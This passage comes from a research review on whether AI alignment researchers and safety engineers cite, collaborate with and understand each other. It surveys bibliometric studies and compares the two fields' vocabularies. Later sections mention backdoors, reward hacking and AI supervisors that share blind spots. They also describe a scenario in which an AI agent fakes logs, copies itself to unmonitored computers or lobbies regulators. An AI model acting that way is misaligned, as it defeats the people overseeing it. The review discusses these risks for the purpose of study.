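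Researchers can also use citations to decide which papers belong to a field. In *Taking census of physics*, Battiston, Musciotto and colleagues started from a core of physics papers and looked for others with more citation links to that core than chance would produce. This method found physics papers published outside physics journals. But if a study sorts papers by whom they cite, a finding that the groups rarely cite each other is partly a result of the sorting. A safer way to study alignment and safety engineering would be to classify papers by content or author, then count citations twice, with the doubtful papers first in one group and then in the other.

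### A database of alignment research

People who catalogue alignment research have had to decide where verification belongs. In 2020, Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released a database of research on the safety of transformative AI. They wanted to help donors assess the organisations doing this research and to support later projects, such as a regularly updated review of the field.

The core of the database was about 360 papers, reports and other formal works published between 2016 and 2020. All were associated with at least one of 17 organisations that focused at least partly on the safety of transformative AI. The organisations included DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as well as CSER and FLI from SafeAI's list of supporters. Another 570 or so items, collected less systematically, were older, less formal or from elsewhere.

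To qualify, a work had to be motivated by the challenge of making transformative AI go well, and had to help with it. It didn't have to mention transformative AI, so that researchers who avoided the subject for the sake of appearances weren't penalised. But the rule excluded any paper that would probably have existed without concern about transformative AI. It generally left out articles on the safety of autonomous vehicles and included articles on decision theory for AGI. It therefore puts most papers from the IEEE vehicle workshops outside alignment, however useful an alignment researcher might find them.

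A comment under the announcement objected to the selection. The commenter had co-written some of the verification work in the database, and asked why similar papers from Zico Kolter's academic group were missing. The missing papers included two well-known methods for proving that small changes to an input can't change a network's answer. The commenter thought the list favoured large organisations, and pointed to two papers that Dan Hendrycks first-authored in the same year. The database included the one with DeepMind co-authors but not the other, which had four times as many citations.

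Riedel replied that the bias was towards safety organisations rather than large ones, since small organisations were often better at answering emails. Riedel added the missing papers but expected to drop them at the next review because their motivation was too near-term. The commenter answered that about half of DeepMind's papers on the list should then be dropped too, since they covered almost identical topics and some built on the Kolter group's work. Riedel agreed that most of them should be dropped.

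The commenter then argued that if a few MIRI researchers had worked on verification and other academics had ignored them, their papers would probably have qualified for the database. The real verification papers, the commenter said, looked like ordinary machine learning because they had drawn many others into the subject. Riedel replied that the hypothetical MIRI papers shouldn't have qualified either, but admitted that an ideal database would include especially notable work.

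The commenter had the stronger argument on consistency, because motivation is hard to see in a paper and in practice the authors' employer is likely to stand in for it. But Riedel also had a practical point, since a rule that admitted everything relevant to safety would include much of machine learning, and the database was a side project. Riedel also said that judging a work's notability would require knowing how often papers on transformative-AI safety in particular cited it. That number is very close to the *C* in the first formula, but the database can't supply it on its own because it had only total citation counts from Google Scholar.

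The dispute also shows that the invented example needs more than two fields. Kolter's group did academic machine learning, and it would be odd to count a reference to its work as contact with safety engineering. A real study should have a third category for machine learning. Otherwise, moving verification out of alignment could make references to people who had never been to SafeAI or written a safety case look like exchange with safety engineering.

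Riedel and Deibel's library would be useful for such a study because it includes the papers they rejected, tagged "NotSafety", and marks borderline cases "AmbiguousSafety". Someone could add the reference lists and see how much the results change when the borderline papers are reclassified. The database is less useful for studying co-authorship because its table of collaborations covers only the 17 safety organisations, so it could show DeepMind working with OpenAI but not with York.

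### Influence without citations

Even with perfect boundaries between the two communities, citation data would miss some influence, most obviously from workshop talks and debates. An engineer's objection at SafeAI could have changed an alignment researcher's next experiment, but the resulting paper would probably not have cited the objection, because it was never published. The same goes for a keynote without a paper.

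Hiring can have a similar effect. An engineer who joins an AI company may teach colleagues to list hazards before testing a system, and the colleagues may regard this as just how their team works. The people who developed a method also drop out of the data once it becomes standard, because authors then cite a textbook or nobody at all.

Some borrowing goes uncredited. For example, if the organisers of WAAS took topics from SafeAI's call for papers, one workshop shaped another's agenda without producing a citation.

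These gaps probably matter more for judging the influence of safety engineering as a whole than for judging the workshops, since what researchers learned from textbooks and new colleagues did not come from the workshops. The workshops could have had influence that citations miss mainly through talks and conversations. Interviews could uncover some of it, and so could the acknowledgements in alignment papers, where authors sometimes thank people for comments they would never cite.

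## What do the citation and co-authorship data show?

No published study appears to have counted citations between the engineering workshops and alignment papers. The closest evidence comes from researchers who mapped AI safety for other purposes, and from two recent studies of the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. Most of the maps use data that end between 2019 and 2022, but they are still useful here because SafeAI held four of its five meetings in those years.

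### Citation clusters

If alignment researchers and safety engineers had often cited each other, some of their papers should be grouped together on a map of citations. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) used such a map from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University think tank where Toner and Acharya worked. The center had sorted a very large collection of papers into clusters by their citation links. Papers in a cluster generally cite each other more than they cite papers elsewhere.

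Toner and Acharya looked for clusters of papers on robustness (keeping a system reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) and reward learning. They chose keywords for each subject and found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were AI papers. They cut the list to 13 by reading titles, then sampled papers from each cluster and kept the eight in which at least 40% seemed relevant to safety. A ninth cluster, on AI risk and the future of AI, didn't fit any of the three subjects, but they described it in an appendix.

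| Subject | What the cluster mostly contains | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail | 4,406 |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, poisoned training data and backdoors | 967 |
| Robustness | Testing and verification of machine learning systems | 781 |
| Interpretability | Making models easier to interpret, especially neural networks | 3,521 |
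| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from people and work with them | 2,252 |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from people's behaviour and feedback | 1,352 |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots and giving them feedback | 435 |
| Total of the eight | | 15,197 |
| AI risk (appendix) | Philosophical and some technical work on AI risk and AGI | 1,268 |

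Of the eight clusters, testing and verification is the closest to the engineering workshops, and it has about 5% of the papers. Reward learning is in other clusters, as is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that turned worries about advanced AI into technical research problems. "Concrete Problems" was the second most cited work in the AI-risk cluster. This pattern is what one would expect if alignment researchers and engineers seldom cited each other.

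Papers in separate clusters might still cite each other fairly often. Alignment research itself is spread over several of these clusters. "Concrete Problems" shares its cluster with Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but not with the papers on inferring goals from behaviour, although many alignment researchers worked on that problem. So two clusters can belong to one community. Toner and Acharya didn't report how many citations ran between the testing cluster and the others, which would settle the matter. They also thought that much of the reward learning work had little to do with alignment and dealt with problems like making robots respond better to individual users. The distance between testing and reward learning is therefore partly a distance between testing and robotics.

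The search also favoured the alignment side. Toner and Acharya took their subjects and keywords from a DeepMind blog post, a list of research topics from the funder Open Philanthropy, and a review of work on AGI safety. Some of the keywords are old engineering terms, such as "fail-safe", "safety margin" and "graceful degradation", but they don't include "hazard analysis", "safety case" or "operational design domain".

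A cluster could qualify without those terms if enough of its papers used other keywords, so the rule about AI papers was probably the bigger obstacle. For example, Toner and Acharya would have dropped a cluster of 1,000 papers on the safety of automated vehicles if only 450 were AI papers, even if all 1,000 were about safety. Much of safety engineering therefore could not appear on their list, and its absence is not evidence about who cited it.

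The clusters are also dated, because they come from a version of the map that the think tank replaced in August 2021. SafeAI had met three times by then, and alignment researchers who read a paper from the 2021 meeting would hardly have had time to cite it.

### Where a workshop paper would turn up

Alignment researchers have also assembled collections of their field's work, and their choice of sources shows where they expected to find it. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues released the largest early collection in June 2022, in *Understanding AI alignment research*. They gathered 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, a preprint site. They added material from 14 blogs and personal websites, three wikis, 23 books, a newsletter, and transcripts of talks and interviews.

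Workshop proceedings are not among the sources. By then SafeAI had met four times, and both of the meetings counted above from that period included papers on alignment. The list of sources doesn't prove that the workshop's papers are missing, because they could have entered the collection as preprints or among the 323 reports that existed only as PDF files. But it does suggest that people who were willing to scrape personal blogs for alignment research didn't think of going through the proceedings of an AI safety workshop. This is probably the most direct evidence in these studies about the two communities, though it comes from a table of sources and not from any analysis.

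Part of the reason may be how Kirchner and colleagues collected papers. For the preprints, they extended a 2020 collection by Riedel and Deibel, apparently the database whose rules generally left out work on autonomous vehicles. They then added papers from other alignment bibliographies and the Alignment Newsletter, so they could easily have missed whatever those earlier collectors had missed.

Kirchner and colleagues went on to sort the forum posts and preprints into five groups. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that documents with similar text got similar numbers, compressed each list to two numbers, and ran k-means, the same clustering algorithm that IBM's researchers used to find poisoned images. They named the groups after looking at the most prolific authors and the most common words:

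- Agent alignment (567 documents) is about systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning.
- Alignment foundations (988) is about the basic concepts of the field.
- Tool alignment (593) is about systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models.
- AI governance (383) is about how societies should handle the arrival of advanced AI.
- Value alignment (670) is about working out what people want and keeping AI systems from acting against it.

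These sizes add up to 3,201, although there were only 2,845 posts and preprints, so they are best read as approximate.

None of the five groups is about testing, verification or assurance, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers chose the number of groups and acknowledged that the choice was partly subjective. With only five groups, a few dozen papers on verification would have been absorbed into a larger one. The papers were also grouped by the similarity of their text, so the groups can't show who cited whom.

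Another part of the dataset could show how often alignment papers cited work from engineering workshops. Kirchner and colleagues collected all 1,679 arXiv papers from outside alignment that the 707 alignment papers cited. Someone could check how many of these came from SafeAI or an IEEE workshop, though the count would miss papers without preprints. Kirchner and colleagues used them as counterexamples to train a classifier to recognise alignment papers. They ran it on the AI section of arXiv and added the 4,621 papers that it scored above 75%. Since the classifier learned from existing alignment bibliographies, it probably favoured papers that read like familiar alignment work, which would put engineers with a different vocabulary at a disadvantage.

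A newer collection has the same weakness to a greater degree. In 2026, a group of social science doctoral students mapped co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers published between 2015 and 2025. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and more than 95% of the authors were connected, directly or through chains of co-authors. Fewer than 10% had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who most often linked others. The students concluded that AI safety looked less like a unified field than a place where different kinds of institutions exchange knowledge and money.

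But the 200 papers had been picked by hand to represent what practitioners regard as the canon, starting with landmark papers and checking the result against four expert reading lists. One alignment researcher, asked for comments, said that 200 was far too few, because a single fellowship programme had contributed to about 185 papers and adding those listed by similar programmes would probably bring in 400 to 500. Another pointed out that the canon was what a few prominent people and one forum treated as canon, and that "Concrete Problems" alone had been cited by around 5,000 papers.

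The critics' point about selection matters more here than their point about size. A workshop paper could enter this corpus only if alignment researchers already considered it important. An engineer who had no influence on them would be missing, as would one who influenced a dozen minor papers. The tight connections within the network are also not evidence of contact with engineers, because the selection had removed most people who were out of touch with the field.

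### The same field in an engineering database

Searching by phrase finds a rather different field. In *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) analysed 608 documents that used "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. The documents came from Scopus, a large commercial index of journals, books and conference proceedings. Safety engineers are easy to find among them. The University of York has nine documents and DeepMind has seven. Xiaowei Huang, one of SafeAI's organisers, is at the centre of the co-author map. "Safety engineering" is the sixth most common keyword, attached to 52 documents.

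Engineers might seem well established in AI safety from this corpus alone, yet go unnoticed in Kirchner and colleagues' data. The difference is largely due to what each collection covers, since Scopus doesn't index forum posts. The make-up of a corpus therefore proves little, and neither collection shows much about whether the two groups read each other. The keyword is also doubtful evidence, because the same list includes "Article" and "Human", which look more like labels that a database adds than words that authors choose.

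Azmi and colleagues' corpus also misses many workshop papers. Its second most common source is CEUR-WS, a free online series of workshop proceedings, with 31 documents compared with 17 from NeurIPS. Azmi and colleagues don't name the workshops, but SafeAI and AISafety both published through CEUR-WS, so some of the 31 are probably theirs. SafeAI's proceedings for 2019, 2022 and 2023 alone contain 76 items, so at least 45 are missing from the corpus, even if every CEUR-WS document came from SafeAI. Some may not have been in the index, and others probably never used either phrase. IBM's backdoor paper, for example, has neither in its title.

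Azmi and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of references crossed between technical and governance papers. This figure doesn't measure how often alignment and engineering papers cited each other, because both would mostly count as technical. The study also gives no breakdown of the figure, and its text and tables give different totals for the citations in the corpus.

In an earlier study, *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) counted papers published up to 2019 on topics from explainability to reward hacking. They adjusted each search until about 90% of a sample of results were relevant. They couldn't find a search that worked for "verifiability", probably the topic on their list closest to the engineers' work, so they left it out of their charts.

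Juric and colleagues do cite one workshop paper that clearly influenced alignment. "Corrigibility", by Nate Soares and three co-authors, appeared at a workshop of the 2015 AAAI conference, four years before SafeAI began. So presenting a paper at an AAAI workshop didn't necessarily keep alignment researchers from noticing it. But all four already belonged to the alignment community, which must have made their paper easier to notice.

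### Counting topics and practices instead

Some researchers have approached the relationship between machine learning and safety without using citations at all. Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, suspected that engineers were adding machine learning to dangerous equipment faster than anyone was checking it. The team, at McMaster University in Canada, went through 16 journals and conferences from 2015 to 2020 and found 140 relevant papers, which they sorted into three overlapping categories:

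- C1 is the use of machine learning in the design of safety-critical systems, such as a better pedestrian detector for a car.
- C2 is the safety of systems that contain machine learning, such as whether a car with that detector is safe to drive.
- C3 is the use of machine learning as a tool for analysing safety, such as predicting from accident records which junctions are dangerous.

C2 is the main subject of the engineering workshops. The number of papers in each category depended on the kind of venue:

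| Venues | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (5) | 14 | 15 | 51 |
| Software engineering (5) | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| Machine learning (6) | 23 | 19 | 11 |

Askarpour and colleagues had expected far more work on C1 than on C2 but found almost the same amount. Their overall totals were 38 papers for C1, 36 for C2 and 74 for C3, slightly below the sums of the columns. The machine learning venues published a few more C2 papers than the safety venues did, so engineers were not the only people studying the safety of learned systems. The researchers still concluded that the machine learning community tended to ignore its effect on safety. That is defensible as a claim about proportions, because the big machine learning conferences publish thousands of papers, and 19 in six years is very few.

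The expected gap did appear when the team added two vehicle conferences, IV and ITSC. They found no C2 papers in six years of IV and only a couple at ITSC, compared with dozens on C1. A change in the search explains part of this gap. At the other venues, a paper's title had to mention both safety and machine learning, but at IV and ITSC machine learning was enough, on the grounds that everything about vehicles concerns safety. The looser search was bound to find more C1 papers, but it shouldn't have excluded any C2 papers whose titles mentioned machine learning, so the near absence of C2 is harder to explain this way.

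During those years, the two conferences also hosted the workshop on "Ensuring and Validating Safety for Automated Vehicles". Either the survey missed the workshop's papers or few of them dealt with machine learning. Either way, the survey fits the participants' complaint that their own conferences underrepresented safety research. An alignment researcher searching the IV proceedings for work on the safety of learned systems would have found very little. The survey doesn't show whether any alignment researchers looked, because it doesn't separate alignment from the rest of machine learning or count citations.

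Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tried something closer to alignment. Navaie, of Lancaster University, took a set of practices partly from safety engineering and checked whether alignment papers followed them. In principle this could detect influence that citations miss. The pilot covered ten papers, four of them on learning from human feedback, three on safety evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness:

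| Practice | Papers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Discusses remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 |
| Meets the standard for openness | 1 |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 |

Navaie put most weight on the last row. When none of *n* papers follows a practice, Navaie's 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 3.84/(*n* + 3.84). For ten papers, the upper end is 3.84/13.84, or about 28%. So if the sample is representative, even ten papers are enough to conclude that independent verification is unlikely to be common in alignment papers.

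But a research paper is an odd place to look for this practice. Other teams usually replicate or audit a result after publication, so a paper can rarely cite a verification of its own main claim. Papers in most other fields would presumably also score close to zero, and Navaie's pilot had no comparison group. One person, who was also proposing the new standards, did all the coding. A larger study with two coders is under way. It would better measure the influence of safety engineering if it also scored papers from before 2019 and papers from a field that has never had contact with safety engineers.

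### The comparison with AI ethics

The largest studies of a divide within AI research are about AI safety and AI ethics, which deals with issues such as bias, privacy and accountability. These studies are useful for comparison, but their results don't apply to engineers. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), one of several works that rely on them, incorrectly describes their main result, which is about co-authorship, as a pattern in citations.

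That result comes from Roytburg and Miller, who started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword searches and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers, and they call this tendency to work within one's own group homophily. Calculated separately for each group, the figure was 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics.

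It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both of its parts. The reason is that a collaboration between the fields counts once in the overall figure but lowers the figures for both safety and ethics. For every 100 links between the fields, the percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics:

- Safety: 277/(277 + 100) = 73.5%
- Ethics: 214/(214 + 100) = 68.2%
- Overall: (277 + 214)/(277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

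The fit is so close that the calculation seems to exclude a third group, the "mixed" authors, who had published on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller put 51% of the authors in the network in this group. If the calculation does exclude them, the 83.1% describes collaboration among only the more specialised half of researchers, and the two fields are less separate than that figure suggests.

Some of Roytburg and Miller's other results are also less dramatic next to the baselines they calculated. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 53% after the labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration has nothing to do with the divide. Only 16.9% of pairs of researchers from different fields could reach each other through at most five links, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. But the figure for pairs within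 ethics was even lower, at 15%. Ethics researchers seem to form a sparse network in general, which accounts for some of the distance between the fields.

The study has a more basic limitation as evidence about safety engineers. All 12 conferences are about AI, language processing, ethics or security. The corpus excludes SafeAI's papers because they aren't in the AAAI conference proceedings. It might include an engineer who published a paper on validation at the main AAAI conference, but that engineer would count as a safety researcher, just like someone from OpenAI. Roytburg and Miller's method can't measure any gap between those two people because both would be in the same group.

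*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined how ethics and safety papers refer to each other's field, using 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers. The safety papers came partly from *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), an earlier review of mostly peer-reviewed work, and partly from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model checked whether each paper referred to the other field. It also scored from 1 to 4 how seriously the paper engaged with the other field's positions, and how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

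They found that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to the other field. They classified 95.4% of all papers as "disengaged", meaning the papers scored 1 or 2 on both scales. This included most of the papers that did refer to the other field. About 87% of the safety papers that mentioned ethics were disengaged.

The 87% is the most useful number here for anyone planning to count citations between alignment and engineering. If alignment researchers cite engineering the way safety researchers cite ethics, most of their references will be passing mentions, and a raw count will overstate the exchange between the fields. The exact figure is uncertain because the scores depend heavily on judgement. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers, agreement was initially only moderate. It improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so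 the final agreement isn't fully independent.

Their safety papers also include work on safety cases, so some safety engineering is grouped with alignment. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate the gap between alignment and engineering. That gap could be narrower than the one between safety and ethics, since both groups do technical work and neither probably sees the other as a rival for public attention. It could also be wider, because safety and ethics researchers argue with each other in public, while many alignment researchers, according to Englander, had never heard of assured autonomy.

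### What a direct count would need

Indirect evidence makes it plausible that alignment researchers rarely cited the workshops. By about 2021, testing and verification had a citation literature separate from reward learning and from general writing on AI risk. The largest collection of alignment research, assembled a year later, didn't include safety workshops among its sources. This evidence doesn't give a citation rate, and it can't show whether the gap was wider than is usual between neighbouring fields.

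Counting citations directly would be a small project compared with these studies. Of the 76 SafeAI items counted earlier, 12 are on alignment. Citations to those 12 would mostly show alignment researchers reading each other, so the count should cover the other 64. For each, someone would need to collect the citing papers, remove self-citations, and sort the rest into alignment, safety engineering, other machine learning and everything else.

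It would be better to count how many of the 64 papers have at least one alignment citation than to add up all the citations. If only 3% of the 741 citations to IBM's backdoor paper were alignment citations, that would be 22, perhaps more than all the other papers had together.

The count would also need a comparison group. Workshop papers often attract few citations from anybody, so if alignment researchers had cited only five of the 64, they might have ignored engineers or just treated these papers as everyone else did. A suitable group would be papers from a safety workshop at a machine learning conference such as NeurIPS, matched for age and total citations. If alignment researchers had cited those papers much more often, the low citation rate of workshop papers in general would not explain the difference.

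## Did the two fields use different words for the same problems, or study different problems?

If alignment researchers seldom cited the workshops, it may be because they didn't recognise the papers as relevant. Toner and Acharya's keywords for AI safety didn't include "hazard analysis" or "safety case", and an alignment researcher looking for work on reward hacking would probably have skipped a paper about incomplete requirements. Translating the engineers' terms would have solved that. But if the two fields were working on different problems, translation wouldn't have made the papers useful to alignment researchers.

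One way to tell is to try a method from one field on the matching problem in the other. If it works after a change of terms, the two fields were using different words for the same problem. If it needs something that the other problem doesn't provide, such as a complete list of what the system must do, the problems are different.

### Translating the terms

John McDermid, who joined SafeAI's organisers in 2020, and two colleagues at York compared the two vocabularies in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025). They call traditional safety engineering "downstream" because engineers assess a product where people will use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because frail people may move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before maintenance. "Upstream" safety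 deals with an AI model's general abilities, such as whether it could evade human control or help someone build a weapon, before anyone has settled on a use.

A cleaning robot whose only objective is to remove as much dust as possible might tear open a cushion to get at the dust inside. An engineer would say that the requirements were incomplete, since nobody wrote that the robot must leave the furniture intact. An alignment researcher would call the behavior specification gaming. Both mean that the robot followed its written objective in a way its designers didn't want.

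The phrase "incomplete requirements" does not convey that the robot is searching for the best plan. Suppose that one in 10,000 of its possible plans destroys furniture, and that these plans remove more dust than any harmless plan. A robot that picks a plan at random has a 0.01% chance of destroying something. A robot that compares 10,000 random plans and picks the one that removes the most dust will destroy something if even one of them is a bad plan, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. With 50,000 plans, the probability is over 99%. So a gap in the requirements that rarely causes harm in a weak system can make harm nearly certain in a strong one.

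In 2026, a systems safety engineer who also worries about existential risk from AI described designing autonomous systems as though each were "a brilliant but recalcitrant child". The engineer's team kept asking how a system would fail if it interpreted their intentions in the narrowest or most inconvenient way. The engineer saw specification gaming as the same problem under a different name.

McDermid and colleagues classify reward hacking as "physics of failure", a general way in which failures come about, rather than as a hazard or a specific failure. Metal fatigue is similar, because an engineer who knows about it still can't say which part of which aircraft will crack. To find out what reward hacking could do in a particular product, they suggest adapting HAZOP, a method in which engineers go through a design with prompts such as "omission" (something doesn't happen when it should) and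 "commission" (something happens when it shouldn't). They describe the adaptation as speculative and leave it to future research. The translation between the two fields was therefore still unfinished in 2025, six years after the first SafeAI, which suggests that it takes more than matching terms.

Another natural pair is leaving the operational design domain and distributional shift, which means that the data a system meets in use differ from its training data. Both put the system in conditions its designers didn't prepare it for, but either can happen without the other. Suppose a carmaker trains a car on French roads and declares that it may drive in France and Germany. When the car crosses into Germany, the data shift but the car stays inside its domain. If the training data include plenty of heavy rain but the carmaker forbids driving in it because braking takes too long, a storm takes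 the car outside its domain without any shift in the data. Software that detects unfamiliar inputs might catch the change at the border but would miss the storm.

McDermid and colleagues use the same border to show how many specific questions the general term leaves unanswered. An engineer has to ask whether German signs differ from French ones, whether identical signs mean the same thing in both countries, and whether they are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can read them.

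The next four pairs also draw on their comparison, though the last column goes beyond it in places.

| Alignment | Safety engineering | What matches | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model for dangerous capabilities | Assessing a "safety element out of context", a part whose final product is still unknown | Both assess a component before anyone knows its use | A car motor fits into a handful of layouts, while a general model has countless uses |
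| An AI that works as designed but has the wrong goal | An unsafe "intended function" | Harm occurs although nothing has broken | Engineers can usually read a function from the design, but not a trained model's goal |
| An AI supervisor with the same blind spots as the AI it checks | Common mode failure | Two safeguards fail together for the same reason | Ordinary components don't learn to game their tests |
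| Theft of a model's parameters | A "particular risk", such as an aircraft engine that bursts | One event can have far-reaching consequences | Engineers can work out where engine fragments might go, but not where a stolen model might |

Common mode failure is the safety engineering concept that applies most directly to AI. Suppose two AI supervisors each miss one dangerous action in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same action one time in 10,000. If half of each supervisor's misses come from a shared blind spot, both miss about one in 200, or 50 times as many. An engineer would advise using different models with different training data, for the same reason that backup hydraulic pumps should differ in design. McDermid and colleagues apply this reasoning to a proposal that developers might one day rely on an AI adviser to vouch for another AI's safety.

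### Does meeting the objective make a system safe?

The two fields can also misunderstand each other because they use the word "safety" for different things. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that AI researchers who equate safety with alignment are talking about what engineers call a system requirement, which is something a system has to do to satisfy its stakeholders. Value alignment, which means that a system's goals and behaviour match human values, is one such requirement, Khlaaf reasoned, because what stakeholders want depends on their values. Safety means preventing the system from harming people, nature or property, and a system can do harm while meeting its requirements perfectly.

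Khlaaf's example is a self-driving car that has to get into the correct lane before a turn. The car could meet this requirement by swerving in front of someone. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. If a driver behind has to slow from 14 to 10 metres per second, the car must give that driver at least two seconds to do it. Engineers arrive at this rule by asking what harm a lane change could do, not where the passenger wants to go. In Khlaaf's view, treating the two questions as one had let AI developers "abdicate safety".

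The argument works well against a narrow idea of alignment, that an AI should do what its user intends. An AI that helps its user make a bomb meets that standard but is unsafe. Many alignment researchers, however, mean something broader. If the car's objective captured everything people care about, it would include not forcing other drivers to brake hard, so the lane change would also be a failure of alignment. Khlaaf's own definition of safety also refers to "undesirable" effects, and what counts as undesirable depends on someone's values.

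Khlaaf answered that even when designers try to build harm prevention into a system's values, they still need separate risk assessments, because a well-intentioned specification can have effects that nobody has explored. The point is sound because intending an objective to cover safety doesn't show that it does. So the disagreement over whether alignment is a kind of safety is mostly about words, but engineers can fairly ask for an independent search for hazards either way.

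### Models and whole systems

Roel Dobbe of TU Delft objected instead to looking for safety inside the model at all. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the work of Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents in systems that rely on software. One of Leveson's lessons is that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Dobbe criticised "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" for concentrating on the AI's internals and neglecting the people and organisations around it.

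Testing a crime-prediction model on its own would not reveal problems that arise from how police make arrests. Engineers might remove a measurable bias from the model's predictions, but officers would still decide whom to stop, and might still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police. If the developers then retrain the model on those arrests, the bias returns.

Dobbe took this view to SafeAI a month later. In the slides for an invited talk there, Dobbe (2022) notes that people understand, formalise and experience safety differently. So alignment researchers could have heard the systems argument at the workshop, from a speaker who thought their field was looking in the wrong place.

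*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responded to the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts, with examples of how a technology can be reliable but unsafe, or unreliable but used safely. More accurate facial recognition can help its owners persecute a minority more efficiently. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but aviation copes because pilots get updates and train for sudden changes. Dobbe concluded that safety is a property of a system in use, so no model can be safe in isolation, and called "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron.

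In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) classed alignment with attempts to improve a component's performance. They disputed the idea that AI is too new for the lessons of disasters such as the Challenger explosion to apply. But they rejected questions about risks from hypothetical future AI. This made it easier to conclude that safety science already suits AI, because it excluded the cases in which alignment researchers most doubt that conclusion.

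One can accept the systems view and still include those cases. *Engineering a Safer World* (2026), an essay by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, takes its title and much of its method from a book by Leveson. In this method, whoever keeps a process safe must be able to observe it, understand it, decide what to do and act. For example, an AI company observes its systems partly through logs, and a regulator acts through rules. The essay considers how each ability could fail if AI got out of control.

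The essay's author thinks AI differs from other technology because it can "act back" on the people and institutions that oversee it. An AI agent could fake its logs, copy itself to computers the company doesn't monitor, or influence the politicians who write the rules. Engineers normally worry that a component will fail, not that it will try to influence its inspectors. The author therefore treats loss of control as potentially a security problem, with an adversary inside the system.

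The difference between studying models and studying whole systems is therefore a weaker reason for having two fields than Dobbe's criticism might suggest. Someone could study both, as aircraft engineers study both engines and air traffic control. The harder question is whether engineers' methods still work when one component may be trying to defeat them.

### Is AI safety a branch of engineering?

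In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) considered what it would mean for AI safety to belong to safety engineering. They defined an "Engineering Conception" on which research counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies the distinctive methods of safety engineering to AI. They argued that if the two fields shared only the aim of reducing harm, the mention of engineering would add nothing.

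A good deal of alignment research would qualify. Harding and Kirk-Giannini thought that work on unfamiliar inputs, adversarial attacks and backdoors could pass as an effort to make components more reliable, and that work on badly specified rewards could pass as hazard analysis. Their examples of what would not qualify include:

- theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals
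- attempts to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is
- philosophical work on what AI systems should align with
- proposals to license AI models according to the computing power used to train them

They rejected the Engineering Conception because it would push such work aside, however much harm it might prevent. They were particularly concerned about harm from autonomous AI agents, for which they saw no analogue in traditional safety engineering. They also rejected the view that AI safety is only about future catastrophes, since that would exclude work on present harms such as bias. They preferred to define AI safety as any research that aims to reduce harm from AI.

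The list of exclusions depends on a narrow idea of engineering. Leveson's account of system safety, which Dobbe quotes, includes political processes and the licensing of critical systems, so a proposal to license AI models could easily fit. The work still excluded is mainly theoretical. That gap is real, because safety engineers don't usually ask what goals an arbitrary intelligent agent would pursue. But it concerns only part of alignment research, and the backdoor and reward problems that both fields share would give a joint workshop enough to discuss.

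*AI Safety for Everyone* reviews 383 papers and presents AI safety as a natural extension of older safety practice. It compares work on safe reinforcement learning to control theory, for instance, and work on accurate classification to reliability engineering. Yet among the eight kinds of risk it identifies, noisy or unusual data was the most common and "undesirable behavior" the least. The leading examples of undesirable behavior were papers on corrigibility and on agents that modify their own code. The continuity is therefore strongest on robustness and weakest on the subjects closest to the core of alignment. The review left out posts on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, where much of the work on those subjects appears, so it probably understates how far the fields differ.

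### When nobody can write the specification

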